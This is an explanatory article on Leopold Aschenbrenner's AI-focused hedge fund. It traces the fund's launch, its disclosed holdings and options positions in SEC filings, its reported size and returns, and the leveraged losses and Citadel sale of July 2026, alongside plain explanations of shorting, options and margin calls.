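# Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Fund and the Financial Stakes of AI Forecasters

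## The essays, the fund and how a hedge fund works

Leopold Aschenbrenner is a German-born investor and a former researcher at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead* ("the essays"), a 165-page series about how fast AI would advance and what the United States should do about it. Its best-known forecast is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, could plausibly exist by 2027. Later that year he opened a hedge fund, Situational Awareness LP ("the fund"), to invest based on the same forecast. A hedge fund is a private pool of money from institutions and wealthy people, and its manager has wide freedom to borrow and to bet on prices falling as well as rising.

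The fund gained 439% in the first half of 2026. In July, after steep losses, it had to sell all its public shares to Citadel, a much larger investment firm, but it kept a stake of about $5 billion in OpenAI's rival Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *The man who wrote the AI-boom bible just got margin-called*. By November 2026, Aschenbrenner was exploring plans to rebuild the fund, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. His case has become the main test of whether investing in AI makes people's predictions about it more believable or less.

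### From Columbia to OpenAI

According to Goldman's (2025) Fortune profile, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, Aschenbrenner entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated as valedictorian at 19. He studied mathematics, statistics and economics there, then researched long-run economic growth at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, and neither role involved managing money.

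In early 2022 he joined the FTX Future Fund, a charitable foundation that Sam Bankman-Fried financed with the proceeds of his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. Its team of four expected to give away billions of dollars. That November FTX collapsed amid fraud, and the foundation collapsed with it. Goldman found no evidence that anyone at the foundation knew the money was stolen. His colleague there, Avital Balwit, later became chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive and got engaged to Aschenbrenner.

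OpenAI hired Aschenbrenner in 2023 for its new "superalignment" team, which worked on how to control AI systems much more capable than their makers. The usual training method relies on people rating a model's answers, and it stops working once the raters can no longer understand those answers.

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* (Woo and Palazzolo, The Information) broke the news, citing a person with knowledge of the matter, but could not establish what he had allegedly leaked. Two months later, Aschenbrenner gave his account in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Leopold Aschenbrenner*). He said the "leak" was a brainstorming document about safety and security on the way to AGI, which he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback after removing a reference to a future computing cluster.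 He said that when he asked which part was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028. He considered that already public because OpenAI had announced a four-year horizon for the superalignment team.

He also described a memo in which he called OpenAI's protection against foreign spies "egregiously insufficient". After a security incident, he sent it to board members, and human resources gave him a formal warning for doing so. He says that when OpenAI dismissed him, it told him this warning was why he was being fired rather than warned again. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois denied the connection, saying that the company appreciated his security concerns but that raising them "did not lead to his separation" (*A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, 2024, a New York Times report reprinted by The Star).

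Both sides accept that leaking was the stated reason, but they disagree about how much the memo mattered. Aschenbrenner's is the only detailed account of what happened in the room. He left without OpenAI shares. He told Patel that the company had offered him equity worth close to a million dollars, and that he turned it down because accepting meant signing a non-disclosure agreement.

### The forecasts an investor could use

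A few claims in the series point directly to investments, though much of it is about espionage, China and the control of superhuman AI. In the introduction to *SITUATIONAL AWARENESS* (2024), Aschenbrenner wrote that computing power for training the largest models was growing by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, a year. Algorithms were becoming more efficient at about the same pace, for a combined tenfold gain each year. This growth had taken models from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student in four years, and he expected another jump of the same size by 2027. *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* projects the cost and power use of the largest training cluster (the mass of linked chips on which a company trains a model). He expected it to cost tens of billions of dollars and draw about 1 gigawatt in 2026, then hundreds of billions and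 10 gigawatts by 2028. By about 2030 it would cost over $1 trillion and need 100 gigawatts, more than a fifth of US electricity production. Total AI investment would rise from $100–200 billion in 2024 to more than $1 trillion a year by 2027. Power would probably be the tightest constraint, because US generation had grown by barely 5% in a decade. The chip components in short supply would be high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins memory to processors.

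A correct forecast earns an investor nothing if everyone else already holds it, because share prices will have risen to match. The investment case therefore also depends on the market having missed what Aschenbrenner sees. At the top of his blog post announcing the essays, he wrote that "Virtually nobody is pricing in what's coming in AI." Patel pressed him on why professional analysts had not noticed if scaling trends implied far more demand for chips and power than Wall Street expected. Aschenbrenner answered that as an economist he used to believe in efficient markets, but had come to think that small groups, such as the AI researchers of San Francisco, could see some things early. He compared them with the people who saw COVID coming in early 2020 and bet against the stock market. His argument rests on that one precedent, and he acknowledged that he might be wrong.

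He was more specific about the order in which he expected the bets to pay off. Nvidia came first, because AI already made up a large fraction of the chip designer's sales, so each doubling of AI spending showed up in its revenue. TSMC, which manufactures the chips, was just as necessary, but AI had been only a couple of percent of its business. As that share grew, TSMC would become worth owning, along with memory makers and power suppliers, and later companies the size of Google. Last, he expected to bet against bonds. If AI caused explosive economic growth, companies would borrow heavily to build and households would see less reason to save, so interest rates would rise and the prices of existing bonds would fall. Shares could also lose value at that stage. "You have to get the timing right," he told Patel, and a firm that bet on AGI before 2030 would not do well if AGI did not arrive.

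### From announcement to first sale

Accounts of when the fund began differ by as much as five months, mostly because they treat different events as the launch.

Patel opened his interview with Aschenbrenner by saying that Aschenbrenner was releasing the essays that day and launching an investment firm. Cowen (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner on AGI, and security matters*, linked to both the essays and the interview on 4 June 2024. Aschenbrenner's undated "About" page on the essays' website also mentions a recently founded firm "focused on AGI". By 23 June, Axios's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness* (2024) was calling him the founder of an investment firm.

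Aschenbrenner planned the fund some weeks before he announced it. In the interview, Patel refers to the departure of the superalignment team's two leaders, who left in mid-May, as the previous week's news. Aschenbrenner must therefore have had his first backers by late May, little more than a month after losing his job. Goldman reported that some former colleagues suspected he had laid the groundwork while still at OpenAI. The speed fits that suspicion, but it also has an innocent explanation, since he reportedly met one of the backers in 2021 and another in 2023.

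Those backers were Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe; Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software platform GitHub; and Daniel Gross, Friedman's investing partner. The Next Web also lists the trading firm Jane Street as a backer and puts the starting capital at about $225 million. Aschenbrenner brought in Carl Shulman as director of research. Shulman is an AI forecaster with long-standing ties to AI safety research, and Aschenbrenner thanks him in the essays for "formative discussions". He had once worked at Clarium Capital, the hedge fund of the technology investor Peter Thiel. In the interview, Patel cited Thiel's fund as an example of a think tank inside a hedge fund. Aschenbrenner replied that it had blown up, which was the case against such ventures, but that he meant to build one anyway and that not blowing up was "task number one and two".

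As far as the filings show, outside investors first put money into the fund in autumn 2024. On 30 September 2024 an event page of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) listed Aschenbrenner as founder of Situational Awareness LP. Situational Awareness Partners LP (2025), the partnership that takes in investors' money, first sold interests to investors on 1 November 2024, according to a Form D it filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. A private fund must file this notice within 15 days of its first sale. It reports how much the fund has raised and from how many investors, and this one also gives the minimum investment, $5 million. By the end of December the fund held US shares that had to be reported on Situational Awareness LP's first *Form 13F-HR* (2025), the quarterly list of US-listed shares and certain options that large managers must publish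 within 45 days of a quarter's end. FINTRX's *Situational Awareness LP* records that the fund's management company registered with the SEC as an investment adviser on 24 February 2025.

Goldman's statement that Aschenbrenner launched the fund "at the same time" as the essays is therefore correct for the announcement, but the money came about five months later. Son (2026), in *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*, dates the launch to July 2024, which matches neither event. The Form D covers only one partnership, so earlier trading through another vehicle is possible, but none of these records shows any.

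People who believe in a new technology usually back startups, and an early report in The Information, which caruso quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that the new firm would do so. One of the fund's investors asked Aschenbrenner why it focused on the stock market instead. According to the investor, who spoke to Goldman, he answered that AGI would affect the whole world economy so strongly that only the largest and most easily traded markets could capture the gain. The fund later bought private stakes too, chiefly in Anthropic. Patel asked Aschenbrenner why he would start an investment firm at all. He said that capital would matter a great deal in the decade after AGI, and that AI experts inside the big laboratories could not speak freely, whereas an independent firm could advise governments and argue in public. He also repeated a friend's joke that the firm was a perfect hedge for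 him, because the fund would make him rich if AGI arrived and his own intelligence lost its market value, and if AGI did not arrive, he would still be clever and in his twenties.

### Investing terms, with examples

The prices below are invented and leave out interest and trading costs.

An investor who buys ten shares at $100 holds a long position. If the price rises to $120, the investor gains $200, and if it falls to $80, the investor loses $200. A short position gains when the price falls. The investor borrows ten shares, sells them at $100, and must buy them back later to return them. If the price falls to $80, the investor gains $200. If it rises to $150, the investor loses $500, and the potential loss is unlimited because a share price has no ceiling. Many hedge funds hold both kinds of position, such as long in chipmakers and short in software companies. Such a fund can profit in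 a falling market if software falls further than chips, but it loses on both positions if chips fall and software rises.

An option is the right to trade shares at a set price until a set date. A call gives its owner the right to buy, and a put the right to sell. Suppose a call on 100 shares at $100 each costs $500. If the shares reach $120, the call is worth $2,000, four times what the investor paid. If they finish at $100 or lower, the investor loses the $500. A put with the same price and cost would be worth $2,000 if the shares fell to $80. Either option covers $10,000 worth of shares at the outset, which is called its notional value and is twenty times what the investor has at risk. Funds report options on Form 13F at notional value, so a fund's published positions can look far larger than what it spent.

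Leverage means investing with borrowed money. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the fund borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own. At the lower figure, a fund with $100 million of capital borrows $300 million and buys $400 million of shares. A 10% rise in the shares earns $40 million, a 40% return on its capital, and a 10% fall loses the same amount. After a 25% fall, the shares are worth only the $300 million the fund owes, and its investors have nothing left. If the fund borrows four dollars for each of its own, a 20% fall wipes out its investors' money.

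In practice the lender steps in well before that. Hedge funds borrow from prime brokers, banks that lend them money and hold their securities as collateral. Suppose the broker requires the fund's own capital to be at least 20% of its holdings. The share starts at 25%. After prices drop 10%, the holdings are worth $360 million against the same $300 million debt, which leaves $60 million of capital, or less than 17%. The broker then makes a margin call, a demand for more collateral or for repayment. To get back to 20%, the fund can pay down the loan with $12 million in new cash or by selling $60 million of shares. Large sales in a falling market push prices down further and can set off another margin call. Many of Situational Awareness's investors had agreed to leave their money in for years, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in PYMNTS's *Ex-OpenAI Prodigy Turns $1.5B Hedge Fund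 Into AI Bet*. These agreements stop investors from pulling out in a panic, but banks can still make margin calls.

Fund managers usually charge a yearly management fee on the money they manage and a performance fee, which is a share of the profits. The Form D confirms that Aschenbrenner's fund charges both, without giving the rates. It also names him as manager of the company that controls the partner receiving the share of profits. If the performance fee is 20%, an investor whose $1 million grows to $1.5 million pays $100,000 and keeps $1.4 million. If the fund then loses half its value, the investor is left with $700,000. The manager earns no performance fee for the bad year, but ordinarily keeps the $100,000 from the good one.

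## The fund's size and disclosed holdings up to June 2026

Outsiders know the fund's investments mainly from its Form 13F filings, which cover seven quarter-ends from December 2024 to June 2026. The totals on these filings rose from $254.8 million to about $20 billion. They are a poor guide to the fund's size, although news reports often equated the two. In the first quarter of 2026, for example, the total more than doubled while the value of the reported shares fell slightly.

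### What a Form 13F shows and omits

Managers must file Form 13F once they control $100 million of certain securities, mostly US-listed shares and exchange-traded funds (baskets of shares that trade as a single share). Each line gives the issuer, the type of security, the number of shares and their market value at the end of the quarter, according to the SEC staff's *Frequently Asked Questions About Form 13F* (2026). Managers have 45 days after the quarter ends to file, so a filing published in mid-May may list shares that the fund sold in April.

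The form omits short positions, and managers may not subtract them from long ones. A fund that owns one million shares of a company and has sold two million short therefore reports one million shares, as if it expected the price to rise. The form also omits shares that trade only on foreign exchanges, stakes in private companies, cash, most bonds, and swaps, which are contracts with a bank that pay out according to a share's price. These gaps matter because Situational Awareness LP describes itself on its website as "a global equity investor". Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness soars past $20bn*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, notes that two of the fund's most successful investments, Anthropic and the South Korean memory-chip maker SK Hynix, fell outside the filings.

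Options are the hardest part of the filings to read. A manager lists the calls and puts it has bought, but not those it has written (sold to someone else). Under SEC guidance, most columns describe the underlying shares, so bought options appear at notional value. The fund's March 2026 filing, for example, lists 2,855 ordinary Nvidia shares at $498,000 and puts covering 8,992,300 Nvidia shares at $1.568 billion, both about $174 per share. The form has no column for what the fund paid for the puts, the price at which it could sell the shares, or the date the puts expired.

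Some published accounts misdescribe how 13F filings report options. Goldman wrote in the 2025 Fortune profile that the filings omit derivatives, a category that includes options, although the same article cited $459 million of Intel calls from one of them. *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* (Goldman, 2026) repeated the error. Fintelio's help page on 13F tables wrongly describes the value column as the value of the option contract. A reader who relied on that description would think the fund had spent $459 million on Intel calls, when it had bought the right to purchase shares worth that much.

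### The first five filings

The table lists shares at market value separately from options at notional value. The figures up to December 2025 come from SEC records that the blogger Kian Kyars (2026) compiled. The March 2026 figures combine data from Manuel's *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) with the options total from Blarkad's *Situational Awareness Partners LP*.

| Quarter ending | Lines | Total ($m) | Shares ($m) | Calls, notional ($m) | Puts, notional ($m) |
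|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | 255 | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| March 2025 | 12 | 1,006 | 546 | 460 | 0 |
| June 2025 | 9 | 2,123 | 1,100 | 453 | 570 |
| September 2025 | 28 | 4,138 | 2,243 | 1,008 | 887 |
| December 2025 | 29 | 5,517 | 3,914 | 1,594 | 9 |
| March 2026 | 42 | 13,677 | 3,856 | 1,362 | 8,459 |

The first filing listed six companies, none of which builds AI models. Three of them (Vistra, Talen and Constellation) produce electricity, and they made up 43% of the total. The largest holding was Marvell, a chip designer. The other two, Vertiv and Modine, make cooling equipment.

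By March 2025 the fund had sold Marvell and Vertiv and held calls on 20.2 million Intel shares, which made up nearly half the total. It reported calls on the same number of shares in four consecutive filings. Their notional value rose from $460 million to $747 million by December 2025, entirely because Intel's share price rose from about $23 to $37. Goldman reported that Intel had climbed after the US government and Nvidia each bought a stake in it. By the end of March 2026 the fund no longer held the calls and instead held puts on 3.6 million Intel shares.

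The March 2025 filing also listed the first of the fund's holdings in companies that had built their facilities for bitcoin mining. Mining uses a lot of electricity, so these companies already owned large sites with power connections, which AI developers were short of. Several began renting the sites out for AI computing. By September 2025 the fund owned about $1 billion of shares in seven of these companies, 45% of all the shares it reported, and the largest of these holdings was Core Scientific.

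Core Scientific is also the one company where outsiders could see the fund's trades between quarter-ends. An investor who acquires more than 5% of a company's shares and may want to influence it must file a separate notice, Schedule 13D. Kyars found that the fund disclosed a 5.8% stake in August 2025, for which it had paid $213 million. It sold 1.6 million shares the day after filing, started buying again on 9 September, and held 9.4% by 14 October. The 13F for that period has one line for the position, which gives the number of shares held on 30 September.

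The fund was betting against chipmakers as early as June 2025. The largest position in that quarter's filing was a $570 million put on the VanEck Semiconductor ETF, which holds the main chip companies. In September the fund had a smaller put on the same ETF and others on Nvidia, Broadcom, TSMC and Micron, totaling $696 million. It also held shares, calls and puts in CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips. All the puts on chipmakers were gone by the end of December.

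In the last quarter of 2025 the fund raised its shareholding in Bloom Energy from $44 million to $876 million. Bloom makes fuel cells that generate electricity on site, so a data centre can run without waiting for a grid connection. Goldman called Bloom the fund's largest holding, which is true counting only shares. If call options are included, CoreWeave was larger, at $1.21 billion compared with $911 million for Bloom. The fund had also built positions in Lumentum, which makes optical parts for data centres ($479 million), and SanDisk, which makes flash memory ($250 million).

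### The March 2026 filing, line by line

The next filing drew far more attention than the earlier ones. The fund submitted it at 6:33 p.m. on Friday 15 May 2026, too late for the SEC to post it that day, and investors spent the weekend guessing at its contents, according to Manuel. Because the SEC didn't post it until Monday, trackers date it differently, with Blarkad giving 15 May and Arkolith 18 May. The filing's total was $13.68 billion, up 148% in three months.

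Of that, $8.46 billion was the notional value of puts. The biggest were on the VanEck ETF ($2.04 billion), Nvidia ($1.57 billion), Oracle ($1.07 billion), Broadcom ($1.01 billion) and AMD ($969 million). About $7.4 billion of the puts were bets against chip stocks, though headlines described the full $8.46 billion that way. The other puts were on Oracle, which sells software and cloud computing, Corning, which makes glass and optical fibre, and Infosys, an Indian IT services company.

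The remaining $5.2 billion was in positions that gain when prices rise. Calls, mainly on Micron, SanDisk and TSMC, made up $1.36 billion at notional value. Shares made up $3.86 billion, led by Bloom Energy ($879 million), SanDisk ($724 million), CoreWeave ($556 million), IREN ($401 million) and Core Scientific ($389 million). Only the share values indicate roughly how much money the fund had in a position.

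Between December and March, the fund's reported puts grew from $9 million to $8.46 billion, a rise larger than the entire increase in the total. Its shares fell from $3.91 billion to $3.86 billion and its calls from $1.59 billion to $1.36 billion. These figures rule out Manuel's explanation, which attributes about a third of the quarter's growth to new money from investors and the rest to rising prices.

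The filing also does not show that the fund was betting $3.2 billion against AI, which is the amount by which the puts' notional value exceeds the other holdings. If the puts cost, for illustration, 5% of their notional value, the fund would have spent $423 million on them and could lose no more than that on them, while its $3.86 billion of shares could in principle lose everything. How much the puts would gain in a fall depends on their terms. A right to sell Nvidia at $170 becomes valuable after a small drop from $174, while a right to sell at $100 pays off only in a crash. The fund might also have written other puts to recover part of the cost, which would cap its gain and would not appear on the form.

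Commentators disagreed about the purpose of the puts. Josh Kale, an analyst whom Manuel quotes, thought Aschenbrenner "may have just called the top" of the market, while Manuel saw the puts as insurance for a fund that remained heavily invested in AI. Insurance looks the better reading, although a manager can want protection and also think that Nvidia is too expensive. The puts were more than twice the size of the shareholdings on the same filing, which seems to support Kale, but the filing leaves out SK Hynix and Anthropic. Both would probably fall in a general sell-off of AI companies, so the fund had more to insure than the filing shows. The position was six weeks old when the public saw it, and chip stocks had risen sharply in the meantime.

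The delay is a problem for anyone who copies such a fund. Earlier in 2026, the trading platform Autopilot introduced a feature that let customers mirror the positions in the fund's filings, according to Hedgeweek. A customer who used it in May was buying the fund's March portfolio without its short positions, foreign shares or private stakes.

### Micron and the June 2026 filing

Reports conflict over whether the fund was betting on or against Micron, the largest US maker of memory chips. At the end of March 2026 it was doing both. It owned 17,362 shares worth $5.9 million, calls on 1.25 million shares ($422 million) and puts on 1.73 million shares ($584 million). The position looks small and bullish in HoldingsIntel's *Situational Awareness LP's holdings in MICRON TECHNOLOGY INC*, which counts only the shares for that date, but large and bearish in any account that counts only the puts.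 Manuel suggests that the fund expected a big move in the price in either direction. Investors usually combine calls and puts on the same stock for that reason, though the options' terms would be needed to confirm it.

On 30 June 2026, the fund owned 4.8 million Micron shares worth about $5.6 billion, according to HoldingsIntel. *Situational Awareness' 13F Reveals an $11 Billion AI Bet That Unraveled* (Richmond, 2026) reports that CNBC's Leslie Picker put the fund's combined long exposure to Micron and SanDisk at more than $11 billion. The tracker Equibles gives the fund's total for that quarter as $20.35 billion across 24 positions, so the two memory companies made up more than half of it.

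Rising prices explain part of the increase. SanDisk traded at about $635 at the end of March and $2,274 at the end of June, so the SanDisk shares that the fund already owned in March would have grown from $724 million to $2.6 billion without any new purchases. Micron's price also rose, to about 3.4 times its March level, but the fund had owned almost no Micron shares in March, so it must have acquired nearly all of its 4.8 million shares during the quarter. Richmond also lists Bloom Energy and TSMC among the June holdings. *AI天才基金巨亏后清仓 仍紧握50亿Anthropic股份*, from the Chinese financial news site 中财网 (2026), names Bloom, SK Hynix and the cloud company Nebius as major positions. The fund thus entered July with most of its disclosed money in memory, cloud computing and power, shortly before the price falls that forced it to sell.

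### How large the fund was

Published figures for the fund's size range from $100 million to $45 billion, partly because the fund grew and partly because the figures measure different things.

| Date | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, 2024 | Just over $100 million, or $225 million | Investors' first money, according to differing reports |
| December 2024 | $254.8 million | US-listed shares on the first 13F |
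| October 2025 | Over $1.5 billion | Assets under management, according to Goldman |
| March 2026 | $9.28 billion | Gross assets on the adviser's registration form |
| March 2026 | $13.68 billion | 13F total, mostly puts at notional value |
| June 2026 | $20–24 billion | Assets under management, according to press reports |
| June 2026 | $20.35 billion | 13F total, according to Equibles |
| Mid-2026 peak | $45 billion | Assets, on an unstated basis |

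Manuel and Valyu both give $225 million for the launch, and Quiver Quantitative's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s Situational Awareness Surpasses $20 Billion* gives "a few hundred million dollars". The lower figure of just over $100 million might describe only part of the first round of money. The filings don't show which figure is right, because the partnership's first Form D, from September 2024, reported no sales yet and the next total dates from a year later. However, the first 13F is more consistent with the higher figure. Two months after its first sale to investors, the fund held $255 million of US shares and had also bought SK Hynix, which would have required heavy borrowing if it had started with $100 million.

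In October 2025, Goldman reported the fund's size as $1.5 billion. The latest 13F at the time, for June, totalled $2.12 billion, but nearly half of that was options counted at notional value. The shares alone came to $1.1 billion.

The $9.28 billion figure comes from Form ADV, on which investment advisers describe their business to the SEC. It counts everything a fund owns without subtracting what it owes, so heavy borrowing makes it larger. Kyars compared it with the December 2025 13F and calculated that the 13F covered 59.5% of the fund's assets. This overstates the coverage because it counts $1.6 billion of options at notional value. The shares alone amounted to 42% of the fund's assets, so a large part of the portfolio was not disclosed in any public filing.

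The hardest gap to explain is between the fund's roughly $20 billion in early June and its peak of $45 billion. Both 中财网 and *“AI股神爆仓”前*, by 鲍奕龙 (Bao Yilong), report the peak figure. The fund's published returns imply a gain of about 46% in June, which would have turned $20 billion into $29 billion. New investors cannot account for the rest, because Form D totals show less than $3 billion coming into the main partnership between March and September. That leaves well over $10 billion unexplained, and the most likely source is borrowing. If so, the $45 billion would be the fund's total assets, including those bought with loans, and the $20 billion would be closer to its investors' share.

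The reported borrowing also suggests that the $45 billion is not all investors' money. If it were, Fortune's ratio of three to four borrowed dollars for each of the fund's own would imply at least $180 billion of holdings, but the June 13F lists $20 billion. Swaps and foreign shares could account for some of the difference but are unlikely to explain all of it. This is an inference, because no source states what the $45 billion includes.

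### Money raised and returns

The total on Form D is cumulative, so it does not fall when the fund loses money or an investor withdraws. Kyars found in the filings of the main partnership, Situational Awareness Partners LP, that it had raised $998 million from 65 investors by September 2025 and $1.76 billion from 93 investors by March 2026. By September 2026 the total had reached $4.35 billion. Investors added about $2.6 billion between March and September 2026, more than in the partnership's first sixteen months, though the totals do not show how much arrived before the July losses. A separate offshore fund for non-US investors had raised $24 million from two investors by December 2024.

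The average investor in March 2026 had put in about $19 million, nearly four times the $5 million minimum. A spokesperson told Goldman that the investors included founders, family offices, institutions and endowments. Bao, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that most of the money came from wealthy individuals, which is unusual for a fund of that size, and that pension funds and similar institutions mostly stayed away because Aschenbrenner had no record as an investor. The individual investors included Dan Sundheim, founder of the hedge fund D1 Capital Partners, and Neil Mehta, co-founder of the venture firm Greenoaks. According to the Form ADV, the management company and people connected with it owned about 4% of the fund.

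The fund lost money at the start of 2025. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that appeared to need far less computing power than rival American models, and shares in chip and AI companies fell sharply. Graham Duncan, an investor in the fund who also advises it, told Goldman that Aschenbrenner and Shulman thought the sell-off was an overreaction and bought more. The fund gained 47% after fees in the first half of the year.

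The fund gained roughly 200% in 2025 and another 270% in 2026 by the end of May, according to unnamed sources cited by Hedgeweek. The same sources put its gain since launch at more than 1,000% after fees. These figures are consistent, since tripling an investment and then multiplying it by 3.7 makes it about 11 times larger, a gain of just over 1,000%. The 439% gain for the first half of 2026, which 中财网 also reports, is harder to check because the reports do not say whether it is after fees. If it is, an investor who put in $1 million at the start of 2025 had about $16 million on paper at the end of June 2026.

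Most of the money came in too late to earn that result. The main partnership had raised $4.35 billion by September 2026, but less than $1 billion of that had arrived by September 2025, and only that money could have been invested for all of the fund's best nine months.

### The Anthropic stake

Hedgeweek reports that the fund invested in Anthropic's February 2025 fundraising round, which valued the company at $61.5 billion. By June 2026 the stake made up about 20% of the portfolio, or a little more than $4 billion of just over $20 billion in assets. At the end of July, 中财网 put the stake at about $5 billion and Anthropic's most recent valuation at $965 billion. At those figures, the fund would own roughly 0.5% of the company.

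Anthropic's valuation had risen almost sixteenfold since the February 2025 round. The fund's gain per share must be smaller, because a company issues new shares when it raises money, and each old share then represents a smaller part of the whole. It is also doubtful that the fund bought its entire stake in that first round. A stake worth $5 billion after a sixteenfold rise would have cost about $320 million, and more after accounting for the new shares, well above the $225 million the fund reportedly started with. The fund may have borrowed or raised the money quickly, but it could also have bought more shares later at higher prices, which would have lowered its overall gain. The reports give the valuation at the time of the purchase but not the sum the fund invested.

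The value of a private stake is also less certain than that of a listed share. The $5 billion figure is based on the price investors paid in Anthropic's latest funding round, and a seller in a hurry may get less. Dina (2026), in *Situational Awareness sold its Anthropic stake at a 20% discount*, relays a Wall Street Journal account of such a sale during the July crisis, but this account conflicts with the reports that the fund kept its shares. At a 20% discount, a stake valued at $5 billion would have brought in $4 billion. Alongside its backer Jane Street, the fund also took smaller private stakes in the AI chip start-up MatX and the data-centre company Fluidstack.

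## The losses of July 2026 and what followed

The fund lost 67% of its value in July 2026. On the morning of July 30, it sold most of its public portfolio to Citadel to repay its lenders. It kept its Anthropic shares, stopped borrowing and survived with roughly $10 billion. The Wall Street Journal, CNBC, Bloomberg, Reuters and the Financial Times did most of the original reporting, and their accounts agree much more closely on the order of events than on the amounts.

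### The sell-off and the 24 July letter

In July, traders began to doubt that spending on AI infrastructure would earn a clear return, and they sold shares in the companies that supply it. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, reports that SK Hynix and SanDisk fell about 30% and that the semiconductor sector had its worst month since 2002. SanDisk lost 56% from its peak in barely a month, and Nebius stood about 48% below its high, according to The Next Web.

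The fund also had short positions in software companies, including Adobe and, according to the news site The Free Press, Salesforce and Intuit. Aschenbrenner expected AI models to make much of their software obsolete. But software shares rose while chip shares fell, so the fund lost on both. Both bets relied on a forecast of rapid AI progress, so a trader who stopped believing it would have a reason to sell Micron and buy Adobe. The software shorts protected the fund against a general fall in share prices, but they added to its losses if investors changed their minds about AI.

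Other traders made the losses worse. According to the Journal's reporting, which Roytburg relays, rivals worked out what the fund owned and sold the same shares short, betting that it would have to sell. The banks made margin calls, and the fund's sales to meet them pushed prices down again. Aschenbrenner later compared the process to a bank run, "vulnerability begetting more vulnerability".

On Friday 24 July, six days before the sale to Citadel, Aschenbrenner wrote to investors that the fund had "not been immune" to the sell-off. The Financial Times saw the letter, and The Next Web reported its contents. He called the moment one of the best times to buy since early 2025, and in a postscript he invited clients to add cash on 1 August. The comparison had some basis, since the fund had bought during the DeepSeek sell-off in January 2025 and done very well from it, but this time it was already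 deep in debt.

It is hard to say whether he knew on the 24th how much trouble the fund was in. The postscript may have been routine, since hedge funds commonly admit new money on the first of a month. But according to Hedgeweek, Reuters reported that the fund explored raising capital before it decided to sell its shares. New cash would have helped it satisfy its lenders. None of the accounts gives the date of the first margin call. If it came before the letter, investors had good reason to want to know about it before sending more money.

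### The attempt to sell Anthropic shares

By Wednesday 29 July the fund was trying to sell part of its stake in Anthropic, its largest private holding. That afternoon someone acting for the fund called David Mann, whose family office owns Anthropic shares, and asked whether he wanted to buy some of the stake overnight. Dina relays that Mann told the Journal he concluded Aschenbrenner "was being forced to sell".

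Anthropic has the right to approve transfers of its privately held shares, so the fund could offer its stake only to firms that already owned some. It approached the venture capital firms Sequoia and Greenoaks, Michael Dell's family office and XN, a New York investment firm. It offered a 20% discount and gave them 12 hours to respond. According to Roytburg, Bloomberg valued the shares for sale at $3.5 billion, which would have been about 70% of a $5 billion stake.

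The fund did not sell the stake. Despite its headline, Dina's article describes an offer that the fund abandoned once it had another way to raise cash. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness explored private asset sales before striking Citadel portfolio deal* cites Bloomberg's report that the talks ended without a transaction. Roytburg, drawing on the Journal and Bloomberg, also writes that the deal fell through and that the fund kept the stake intact. The 20% was therefore the discount the fund offered, and no buyer is known to have paid that price.

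A spokesman for the fund told CNBC that reports that it was trying to sell the stake were "not accurate". That may have been true when he spoke, if the talks had already ended. But if he also meant the day before, his denial conflicts with both Bloomberg's reporting and Mann's on-the-record account.

### The sale to Citadel

While the Greenoaks group worked through the night on the Anthropic offer, the fund was negotiating a much larger sale of its public portfolio, which the group did not know about. Citadel and a rival hedge fund firm, Millennium, both wanted the portfolio. Patrick and John Collison, who had backed the fund at its launch, spent hours at its offices as the talks ran well past midnight. Citadel signed at 9:10 a.m. on Thursday 30 July, twenty minutes before the New York market opened, according to Dina.

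The Journal reported that Citadel paid more than 10% below market value. According to a report on the trading platform Webull, the public portfolio was worth roughly $16 billion, so a 10% discount would have cost the fund about $1.6 billion. That was a small part of what the fund lost that month. Most of the loss had therefore come earlier, from falling prices and from sales to meet margin calls.

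Some outlets, including The Next Web, reported early on that Citadel had bought the entire public portfolio. The Journal and Bloomberg reported that Citadel bought most of it, which fits Reuters's more exact description that Citadel took over the part prime brokers had financed.

Aschenbrenner wrote to investors again that day. According to Reuters reporters Sen and Saini, he said it had become harder to keep the portfolio within its risk limits as positions moved against the fund and "market liquidity dried up", meaning that buyers had become scarce. He wrote that he had removed all leverage, that the fund no longer held short positions, and that he took "full responsibility for these events". The fund was down 67% for the month but still up 80% for the year.

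The shares the fund had given up jumped the next day. Herbst-Bayliss and Mackenzie of Reuters reported that Citadel's stock-focused fund finished July up 14.2% and its flagship fund up 6%. It isn't clear how much of those gains came from the purchase. Citadel owned the portfolio for only the last two trading days of the month, but it had bought at a discount just before prices rose. It then had to reduce its own risk. Its founder, Ken Griffin, said it did this through more than 100 block trades worth over $4 billion.

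Semafor's *High-flying hedge fund sells holdings to Citadel after AI losses* (2026) compared the episode to the 2021 collapse of Archegos, an investment firm that had borrowed heavily to buy a few stocks. The two cases are similar, but Archegos left its banks with large losses and helped bring down Credit Suisse. Aschenbrenner's fund used Citadel's money to pay its lenders, so the losses fell on its investors. Fortune (2026) linked a $15 billion loss at one of those investors, Jane Street, partly to the fund and partly to bad bets on Asian shares.

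### How leverage multiplied the loss

Reports use "three times leverage" in two senses. In one, a fund borrows two dollars for each dollar of its own, so its holdings are worth three times its capital. In the other, it borrows three dollars for each dollar of its own, so its holdings are worth four times its capital.

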